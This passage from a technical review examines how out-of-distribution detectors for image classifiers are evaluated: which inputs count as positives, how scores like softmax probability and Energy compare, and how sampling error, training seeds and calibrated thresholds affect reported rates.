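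For tests with new classes, they propose leaving out misclassified ID images. Counting these images as positives would reward detectors for keeping errors, and counting them as negatives would shift the test's focus away from the new classes. With these images left out, the threshold depends only on correctly classified ID images, as in the lower row of the table.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, count ID errors as negatives but report them separately from new classes. Their threshold keeps 95% of the correctly classified ID images. They tested five scores with several ImageNet classifiers and eight sets of new classes. With a ResNet-50, every score rejected more OOD images at this threshold than at the standard threshold. The maximum softmax probability improved the most and matched newer methods. It also rejected the most ID errors with every classifier,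 but no score was always best on new classes.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison in which the ranking of two scores reversed. With all ID images as positives, the maximum softmax probability accepted 27.5 percentage points more OOD images than GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients. With only correct decisions as positives, it accepted 16.6 points fewer. Averly and Chao also tested GradNorm on a ResNet-50 and found a change much smaller than this 44-point swing, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

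### Why a good OOD score can miss errors

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain why rankings change. In their setting, the system incurs a loss of $\beta$ for every misclassified ID input it accepts and $1-\beta$ for every OOD input it accepts. Rejecting a misclassified ID input therefore always avoids a loss, even if the detector rejected it for looking unfamiliar.

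Many OOD methods replace the softmax probabilities with the logits or the network's internal description of the input. One popular score, Energy, is $\log \sum_k \exp z_k(x)$, which is high if any logit is high. Three invented images show how it differs from the maximum softmax probability:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly one class | 8, 0, 0 | 0.999 | 8.0 |
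| Could be either of two classes | 8, 8, 0 | 0.50 | 8.7 |
| Resembles no class strongly | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 3.1 |

The maximum softmax probability is lowest for the image that the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Energy is lowest for the image that looks least familiar and highest for the ambiguous one. The high score for the ambiguous image helps Energy in a standard OOD test, because that image is in-distribution and keeping it counts as correct.

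Xia and Bouganis measured the effect with ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, which misclassified 19% of the ID images. These are the TNRs when the threshold loses 5% of correct decisions, with the OOD column averaged over nine datasets:

| Score | ID errors rejected | OOD inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Energy | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| ViM | 21.9% | 61.9% |
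| GradNorm | 12.1% | 55.6% |
| SIRC | 47.9% | 65.0% |

Energy still beats the maximum softmax probability on OOD inputs, but calculating from these figures, it lets through about 336 more errors per 10,000 ID images. Energy would need about 4,200 OOD images in the same stream to make up for that if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, or about 2,100 if accepting an OOD image is twice as harmful. The better score therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are, which an operator rarely knows.

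The average also hides differences between datasets. On iNaturalist, Energy did better than the maximum softmax probability in the standard test, but the two had almost the same AUROC, 94.1% and 94.2%, when only correct decisions counted as positives. Xia and Bouganis conclude that Energy's advantage came from scoring ID errors more like correct decisions, with no real improvement on the OOD images.

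SIRC is their own method. It combines a softmax-based score $S_1$, whose maximum is $S_1^{\max}$, with a second score $S_2$ that tends to be low for OOD inputs:

$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

They set $a$ three standard deviations below the ID average of $S_2$, and $b$ to 1 divided by the standard deviation. For an input with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on $S_1$. For an input whose $S_2$ is six standard deviations below the average, the factor is 21. If that input has a softmax score of 0.99, it gets the same combined score, −0.21, as an input with an average $S_2$ and a softmax score of 0.80. In the version shown in the table, $S_2$ is the measure of unusual internal descriptions that ViM also uses. The combination detects as many ID errors as the maximum softmax probability and about eight percentage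 points more OOD inputs.

### Shifted inputs

A classifier trained to recognize dogs may or may not recognize a blurred or sketched one. Some researchers count all shifted images as OOD and want the detector to reject them, while others count them all as ID. Averly and Chao show why neither rule works well, using two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet in the usual way and the other taken from CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. Their detector used the maximum softmax probability, with a threshold that kept 95% of all ID images.

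| Shifted images | Usual training: classified correctly | Usual training: rejected | CLIP: classified correctly | CLIP: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 72.4% | 6.1% | 59.5% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons) | 36.2% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen for being misclassified) | 0.0% | 18.5% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

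Averly and Chao label each shifted image by whether the classifier in use gets it right, because a rule that rejects or keeps all shifted images ignores the classifier's accuracy. CLIP's 7.7% on ImageNet-R would be a poor result if the detector should reject every shifted image, although CLIP classifies far more of these images correctly. Keeping them all would make every rejected sketch a mistake, even though the usual network misclassifies three-quarters of the sketches. With Averly and Chao's labels, the maximum softmax probability generally did best.

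They also found that errors on shifted images were easier to detect with more accurate classifiers, but this is partly an effect of their measure, the F1 score. It combines the share of kept images that are correctly classified with the share of correctly classified images that are kept. A detector that keeps every image has an F1 score of $2a/(1+a)$ at accuracy $a$, so the score rises with accuracy even when the detector rejects nothing. On ImageNet-R, such a detector would score 53% with the usual network and 75% with CLIP.

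*OpenOOD v1.5*, by contrast, adds a "full-spectrum" test in which the ID data include shifted images and the detector should keep them all. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. The table shows how the tests treat each kind of input.

| Test | ID, correct | ID, wrong | Shifted, correct | Shifted, wrong | New class |
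|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OOD test | keep | keep | absent | absent | reject |
| Jaeger and colleagues, new classes | keep | left out | absent | absent | reject |
| Xia and Bouganis | keep | reject | absent | absent | reject |
| Zhang and colleagues, full-spectrum | keep | keep | keep | keep | reject |
| Averly and Chao | keep | reject | keep | reject | reject |

For the full-spectrum test on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added new photographs, art and cartoons, and images with 15 kinds of corruption to the in-distribution test images. The AUROC of most methods on near-OOD sets fell by more than 10 percentage points. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD sets. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop on near-OOD sets, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

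These drops partly reflect the choice of positives. The classifier's accuracy was 76% on the original ID images but 54% once the shifted ones were included, so a perfect detector in this test would keep inputs of which the classifier gets 46% wrong. The test therefore penalizes a score that rejects likely errors. Detectors also seem to react to the shift itself, because GradNorm lost 10 points on the near-OOD sets too, even though it hardly distinguished errors from correct decisions in Xia and Bouganis's test.

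A hospital with a new scanner may want a warning even if the classifier reads the new images correctly, since nobody has checked the classifier on that scanner. The hospital could monitor the scores of all incoming images for a general change, and use a threshold on single images to reject only likely errors. Li and colleagues point out that classifier outputs are poorly suited to detecting such shifts, because designers try to make networks insensitive to them. They also found that Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.

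### When unfamiliarity itself matters

The outlier label is right for users who are looking for unfamiliar inputs, such as a biologist searching camera-trap photographs for unknown species, or a developer collecting inputs to label and add to the training data. The biologist gains nothing from a photograph of a familiar deer that the classifier mistook for an elk. Both users want a score that depends on how unfamiliar an input is, not on whether the classifier mislabels it.

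Krumpl and colleagues tested for this in January 2026 with their 56 versions of ResNet-50. They compared OOD images with correctly classified ID images and, separately, with misclassified ones, and they argue that a robust detector should do well in both comparisons. The table gives AUROCs for three scores. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal representation. The column for all ID images is a weighted average of the two columns before it, based on a classifier with 76% accuracy.

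| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD | All ID against OOD | Correct against wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 87.9% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The maximum softmax probability ranks first if only correctly classified ID images count as positives, and last if all ID images do. GRAM separates OOD images from ID images equally well whether the classifier is right or wrong, which suits the biologist. But it is no better than chance at finding errors, so someone worried about wrong answers would need a second score. GRAM's average also includes easy cases such as handwritten digits. Using a standard ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured AUROCs for GRAM of only 62% on near-OOD sets and 80% on far-OOD sets.

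Another argument for the outlier label is that it gives every classifier the same test. If correct decisions are the positives, the positives differ between classifiers, and classifiers with different errors are again hard to compare. Xia and Bouganis give the extreme example of a classifier that gets only one image right. It would have a perfect result on one of their measures, as long as that image had the highest score. They therefore compare scores only on a fixed classifier. Both they and Averly and Chao report the TNR separately for ID errors and OOD inputs, which at least lets readers see which kind of input a detector catches.

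### Can a classifier recognize what it never learned?

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which first appeared in the conference paper *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. Its internal representations of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54% for detecting the dogs.

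Li and colleagues also tested whether scores based on the logits fail in the two ways shown in the example of cars and trucks, by rejecting ambiguous ID images and accepting confidently labelled OOD ones. For the first, they took ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, and the AUROC for separating these from new classes was only about 60%. They count this as a failure because the photographs are plainly ID. For a user who only wants correct answers, however, rejecting an ambiguous photograph is a mistake only if the classifier labelled it correctly. Accepting a confidently labelled image of a new class is a mistake in every test in the table of treatments. Across 14 ImageNet networks, these scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

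To estimate the best possible performance of a score based on a network's internal features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD images, which a real detector couldn't do. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes stayed more than 5 percentage points below 100%. They call the remaining error irreducible, but the test sets a limit only for linear scores on those features. A score such as GRAM, which also uses earlier layers, might exceed it.

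They also examine several proposed remedies:

- Adding an "anything else" class works for OOD inputs that resemble the training examples of that class. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.
- Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters works less well as ID data accumulate. With unlimited data this uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
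- Modelling how common each input is among the ID data answers a different question from whether it is more likely to have come from elsewhere.

Li and colleagues illustrate the last point with single-number inputs drawn from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for ID and 2 for OOD. A detector based on a perfect model of the ID data rejects numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring larger numbers as more likely to be OOD gives 92.1%, because large negative numbers are almost never OOD. But choosing that score requires knowing which side the OOD inputs lie on. Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Like the likelihood ratio, that probability depends on which OOD inputs one expects.

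## Sampling error and thresholds that do not carry over to new data

A detector's TNR at 5% FNR is an estimate from a limited number of test inputs. With 500 errors in the test set, chance can easily move it by four points in either direction. The threshold is also an estimate, so when it is applied to new data, the share of inputs that the detector should keep but rejects usually differs from 5%, and is sometimes as high as 10%.

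### Two sources of chance variation

Suppose a test contains $n$ positives and $m$ negatives, and the FNR is fixed at $\beta$. Koopmeiners and Feng (2011), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Sequential Empirical ROC, PPV and NPV Curves*, derive the approximate variance of a point on the ROC curve. They write about medical tests, where patients with the disease correspond to the inputs a detector should reject. In the terms used here, their result is

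$$\text{Var}(\text{TNR}) \approx \frac{\text{TNR}\,(1-\text{TNR})}{m} + g^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n}$$

The first term is the sampling variance of a proportion, since another sample of $m$ negatives would contain a few more or fewer that the detector can catch. The second term comes from the threshold. A threshold that misses exactly 5% of the positives in the test would miss slightly more or less than 5% of all positives, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)/n}$. The slope $g$ converts this into an error in the TNR. If raising the FNR from 5% to 6% raises the TNR by three points, $g$ is 3. It equals the density of the negatives' scores at the threshold divided by the density of the positives' scores there. Readers with the full ROC curve can estimate $g$ by dividing the difference between the TNR at 6% FNR and at 4% FNR by two points.

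For a TNR of 50%, the first term gives a standard error of 2.2 points with 500 errors and 5 points with 100. If $g$ is 3 and the test has 500 errors and 9,500 correct answers, the threshold contributes 0.7 points. This raises the total standard error only to 2.3 points, for a 95% interval of about 45% to 55%. With 200 correct answers, the threshold contributes 4.6 points, and more errors in the test wouldn't reduce that.

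The slope differs a good deal between detectors. For the three detectors of the normal model, with 500 negatives, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Detector | TNR at 5% FNR | Slope $g$ | Standard error, 9,500 positives | Standard error, 200 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 65% | 7.2 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| Equal | 75% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Wide | 85% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Narrow has the steepest slope because its negatives' scores are so tightly clustered.

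The formula also assumes that the score was fixed before the test. Hsu and Lieli (2021), in *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices*, show that fitting and evaluating a score on the same data generally changes how much the ROC curve varies, so the usual intervals can be wrong. An independent test sample solves this, but they point out that it leaves less data for the comparison and makes the result depend on how the data were split.

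### Intervals at a fixed threshold and at a fixed rate

When a detector's threshold is already set, its FNR and TNR are two separate proportions, each with its own sampling error. Their intervals together form a rectangle, for example an FNR between 4.6% and 5.4% and a TNR between 46% and 54%. The TNR at a fixed FNR of 5% has only one interval, but it has to include the uncertainty about which threshold gives that FNR.

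Robin and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for a clinical grading scale that predicts outcomes after a brain haemorrhage, counting patients who will do well as positives. At one threshold, the intervals ran from 1.1% to 11.0% for the FNR and from 26% to 54% for the TNR. At a fixed FNR of 10%, the interval for the TNR ran from 33% to 69%. The researchers warn against reporting only the TNR interval for a set threshold, because the FNR at that threshold is also uncertain.

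The bootstrap gives such intervals without a formula. For the TNR at 5% FNR, it works as follows:

1. Draw 9,500 correct answers at random from the 9,500 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Draw 500 errors from the 500 in the same way.
2. Find the threshold that loses 5% of the redrawn correct answers.
3. Record the share of the redrawn errors below that threshold.
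4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded values is the interval.

Redrawing only the errors, or keeping the original threshold, would leave out the second term of the variance. Robin and colleagues' software uses 2,000 repetitions by default. They consider this enough for the first significant digit and recommend 10,000 for the second.

The bootstrap can also show when a small change in the data would greatly change a figure. In the extreme AUROC example, moving a single correct answer raised the TNR from 0% to 100%. About half of the bootstrap samples would give 0% and the rest 100%.

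### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

Two detectors tested on the same inputs tend to succeed on the same ones, so their sampling errors partly cancel when one TNR is subtracted from the other. Suppose detector A catches 250 of 500 misclassified inputs and detector B catches 265 of the same 500, a lead of three percentage points. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the difference, so by that calculation the lead could easily be due to chance.

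But suppose that both detectors catch 245 of the errors, A alone catches 5, and B alone catches 20. Only those 25 errors distinguish the detectors. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that only A and only B catch, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(b-a)^2}{m}}$$

which is 1.0 point here, leaving out the small contribution of the thresholds. The lead is now three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that B is better.

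A paired bootstrap also accounts for sampling error in the thresholds. It resamples the inputs, keeps both detectors' scores for each input, and recalculates both TNRs and their difference each time. Overlapping intervals for two detectors don't show that the detectors are equally good. Robin and colleagues found that an AUROC difference of 1.5 points was statistically significant (p = 0.0000006), while a difference of 2.4 points on the same patients was not (p = 0.3). The two curves in the first comparison were more strongly correlated.

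Pairing works best when the scores come from one classifier. With two classifiers, each redrawn set of images has to be sorted into correct and wrong answers separately for each classifier. The interval then accounts for chance, but the detectors still have different errors to find. Large benchmarks can also produce false differences because they make many comparisons. Among 21 equally good detectors there are 210 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would wrongly show a difference in about ten of them.

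These calculations also assume that the inputs are independent. If 500 errors come from 50 patients with ten almost identical scans each, the test is closer to one with 50 errors, and the standard error is about 7 points instead of 2.2. The same problem arises when OOD images come from the same class. The best detector's TNR of 72.5% on NINCO's 5,879 images has a sampling error of 0.6 points, but the images cover only 64 classes. If the TNRs of the classes had a standard deviation of 25 points, a new choice of 64 classes would move the average by about 3 points.

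### Training the network again

A bootstrap over test inputs treats the network as fixed, but training with another random seed gives a slightly different network with different scores. *DUO* (2026), which presents an OOD detector based on image-generating models, reports the AUROC over five seeds with all other settings unchanged. The standard deviation was 0.4 points with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 1.7 points with CIFAR-100.

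A "±" in a results table often covers only the variation between runs. It leaves out the sampling error of the test set, because every run is tested on the same images. If the standard deviation between runs were 1.7 points, averaging five runs would give a mean with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but a sampling error of 2.2 points would remain no matter how many runs were averaged.

Rates at a set threshold can vary much more between runs than AUROC does. In one test of *TRACE* (2026), a detector of unsafe text from language models, the AUROC over three seeds was 98.4%, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. The share of harmless responses flagged at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The runs ranked the responses almost equally well, but some apparently gave higher scores overall than others, so each new version of a detector needs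 its own threshold.

According to *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025), the detector's random initialization matters much less than that of the underlying network, so training the detector several times on one network would understate the variation. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which tests detectors that use a language model's internal activations, the variation between seeds grew as the test data moved further from the training data. For one detector, averaging over three datasets reduced the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05, on a scale whose best value is 1.

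Reporting the best run instead of the average inflates a result. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measured this effect for detectors of anomalous graphs, such as unusual molecules, and found that taking the best of three seeds added 2.6 points on average. A new method could therefore appear to beat an equally good old one by that much merely because its developers reported their best run and the old method's developers reported an average. If results are normally distributed, a gain of 2.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs.

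Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, counted each training run as one independent observation. They trained ten agents on each of six simulated tasks and fitted the detectors separately to each agent. Thousands of moments from one agent's runs share the same agent behaviour and detectors, so treating them as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Their bootstrap therefore resampled whole agents. To test a difference between two detectors, they repeatedly reversed its sign for a random subset of the agents and checked how often the average difference was at least as large as the observed one. In a pilot with one agent, letting the detector use the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 9 points. The gain was 1 point in the full study, but they had also changed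 how they matched normal and faulty moments, so the extra agents explain only part of the drop.

Results also depend on how the data are split between training and testing. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) adapts cross-validation to this problem. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into several parts and tests on each part once, after training on the others. In the dual version, each part contains every ID class in its usual proportion, but each OOD class goes entirely into one part. A detector that trains on OOD examples, as in Outlier Exposure, is therefore never tested on an OOD class used in its training. When classes have subclasses, such as breeds of dog, every part also contains all the ID subclasses. Otherwise the detector might reject a breed only because it was missing from the training data, and the test would count that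 as a mistake.

As a reference, they repeated random splits 100 times with eight detection methods, and then ran the dual cross-validation ten times. When two methods differed significantly in the reference results for TNR at 5% FNR, the cross-validation detected the difference in 9.8 of ten runs on average. It also showed a difference in 2 of ten runs for pairs that did not differ in the reference, so one round of cross-validation is weak evidence for a small lead. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained vision transformer, so the study doesn't cover variation from pretraining.

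### Setting the threshold before the test

The usual calculation uses the same positives to set the threshold and to measure the FNR. The FNR on the test set is then 5% by construction, but the FNR on new inputs tends to be higher. In the earlier example with 20 correct answers, the threshold was the second-lowest score, 0.61. The 20 scores divide the range into 21 intervals, and a new correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of them. Two of the intervals are below 0.61, so the chance that the new answer scores below the threshold is 2/21, or 9.5%. The detector's TNR of 60% therefore comes with an expected FNR on new inputs nearly twice the reported 5%.

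This bias is negligible in large tests. With 9,500 correct answers, the expected FNR on new ones is 5.01%. But a user still has to set the threshold before the new inputs arrive, and a simple rule does so with a guarantee. Set aside $n$ positives that had no part in training or fitting the detector, calculate

$$k = \lfloor \beta\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and reject every input that scores below the $k$-th lowest of them. A new positive falls below that score with probability at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\beta$. The only condition is that the new positive and the calibration positives are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. With 20 calibration answers, $k$ is 1 and the threshold drops to the lowest score, 0.52. The detector then catches two of the five errors instead of three. With fewer than 19 calibration positives, $k$ is 0 and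 the rule rejects nothing.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for its own OOD detector and notes that a poor model of the ID data makes the detector miss more OOD inputs but doesn't raise the share of ID inputs it rejects.

The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn, and a user has only one. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point this out and propose a stricter rule. The realised FNR varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 1,000 calibration positives and a target of 5%, its standard deviation is about 0.7 points, and in 95% of cases it lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The stricter rule lowers $k$ until the FNR stays at or below the target with a chosen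 probability. The table compares the two rules for the same 5% target, with a probability of 90% for the stricter one.

| Calibration positives | $k$, average rule | Standard deviation of realised FNR | $k$, stricter rule | Average FNR, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.1 points | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 41 | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 472 | 4.7% |

With 1,000 calibration positives, the extra safety would lower the TNR of the detector Equal by about 3 points. Reehorst and Schniter still set the threshold on the test data when they compare detectors. That does little harm with thousands of test images, but it leaves their guarantee untested in those results.

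The rule works well when its condition holds. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew set every alarm threshold on separate fault-free runs by the same agents. On new fault-free runs, the detectors raised alarms at about 4.9% of moments, close to the intended 5%. One detector, whose threshold was based on whole runs, raised alarms at 4.2%.

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to make results from 37 models comparable. Its benchmark, OODConceptBench, tests whether models that match images with text recognize unusual concepts. A model counts as recognizing a concept if the similarity between the image and the phrase exceeds a threshold that at most 5% of background images should exceed for any of the 553 phrases. Each model is calibrated on the same 2,000 images, with the 1,901st-lowest value as its threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.58.

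The background images come in equal numbers from four collections, including handwritten digits and photographs of pets. The guarantee holds for new images from the same mixture, not for each collection separately. Images from one collection could exceed the threshold 20% of the time if images from the other three never did.

### When the inputs change

When a threshold lies at the edge of a distribution, small changes in the distribution can change the error rate considerably. In the normal model, if the scores of new positives are lower by half a standard deviation, an FNR of 5% becomes 12.6%. If their average stays the same but their spread grows by a fifth, it becomes 8.5%. In a real example, Averly and Chao's threshold for ordinary ImageNet photographs rejected about a third of the sketches.

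Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested thresholds with a target FNR of 10% (which the paper calls the false positive rate) in 96 settings with image, text and document data. Thresholds set on the training data rejected 19.4% of the ID test inputs on average. The rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the target depending on the type of network. Thresholds set on held-out inputs from the test distribution rejected 10.0%. If the scores were normally distributed, a widening of the distribution that raised the FNR from 10% to 19.4% would raise a 5% FNR to about 13%.

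The cause was mostly a change in the spread of the network's internal representations, and correcting only their mean didn't help. Balachandran calls this drift between training and test data. Some of it may come from fitting the detector and setting its threshold on the same data, which could be avoided by setting the threshold on a held-out part of the training data.

Luo and colleagues' benchmark contains a more extreme example. To exclude everyday subjects, they measured how far each image was from ordinary ImageNet categories. They set a cut-off so that 5% of their calibration images, which were mostly ImageNet photographs, exceeded it. On other collections, 60% of CIFAR-10 images and 45% of images from STL-10, a similar collection, exceeded the same cut-off. Both collections show familiar things such as cats and trucks, so the higher rates probably come from properties of the photographs,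 such as their size, rather than from their subjects.

Engineering data can violate the condition less visibly. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a detector for a space launcher that examines short windows of each flight's measurements. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't apply, because the calibration and test data are not independent samples from one distribution. When the detector combined the windows into one decision per flight, it flagged 9 of the 60 flights in one familiar class as OOD.

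An operator could try to correct the threshold using the incoming inputs, but without labels there is a limit to how well this can work. Suppose that 1,000 inputs arrive and 145 of them have unusually low scores. They could all be good inputs whose scores have drifted. Or 95 could be the usual 10% of 950 good inputs, and the other 50 could be OOD inputs that look exactly like them. The scores are the same in both cases, so the detector must treat them the same way. To keep the FNR at 10% in the first case, it may reject only 100 of the 145. In the second case it then catches, on average, 69% of the OOD inputs. With $\pi_{\text{OOD}}$ as the share of OOD inputs, Balachandran's general limit is

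$$\text{TNR} \leq \frac{\beta}{\pi_{\text{OOD}} + \beta\,(1-\pi_{\text{OOD}})}$$

This is a worst case, since many OOD inputs resemble unusual ID inputs less closely. Balachandran's correction estimates the share of OOD inputs in the stream and adjusts the threshold accordingly. It kept the FNR below the target in all 1,695 tests with drift, at 4.2% on average, but typically caught only 67% as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labels. Labelling a fresh sample of good inputs from time to time would avoid much of this loss.

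### One threshold for every OOD set

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold without using the OOD test datasets, then applying it to all of them. If the threshold varies by dataset, a table can combine results from thresholds that a detector cannot use at the same time. For example, ODIN can reject 4.7% of CIFAR-10 images and miss 4.7% of TinyImageNet images at one threshold, or reject 18.5% of CIFAR-10 images and miss 18.5% of house-number images at another.

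They allow two ways of choosing it, on ID data or on an OOD dataset reserved for the purpose. They tried the second with CIFAR-100 as the reserved dataset:

| | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images rejected (FNR) | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| TinyImageNet rejected (TNR) | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| LSUN rejected (TNR) | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| House numbers rejected (TNR) | 83.0% | 99.2% |

CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, so catching most of it takes a strict threshold, which produces the high TNRs but also rejects between a sixth and a fifth of the good images. The two detectors also have different FNRs, so their TNRs are not directly comparable. Setting the threshold on held-out ID images avoids both problems, because the user chooses the FNR and can give both detectors the same target.
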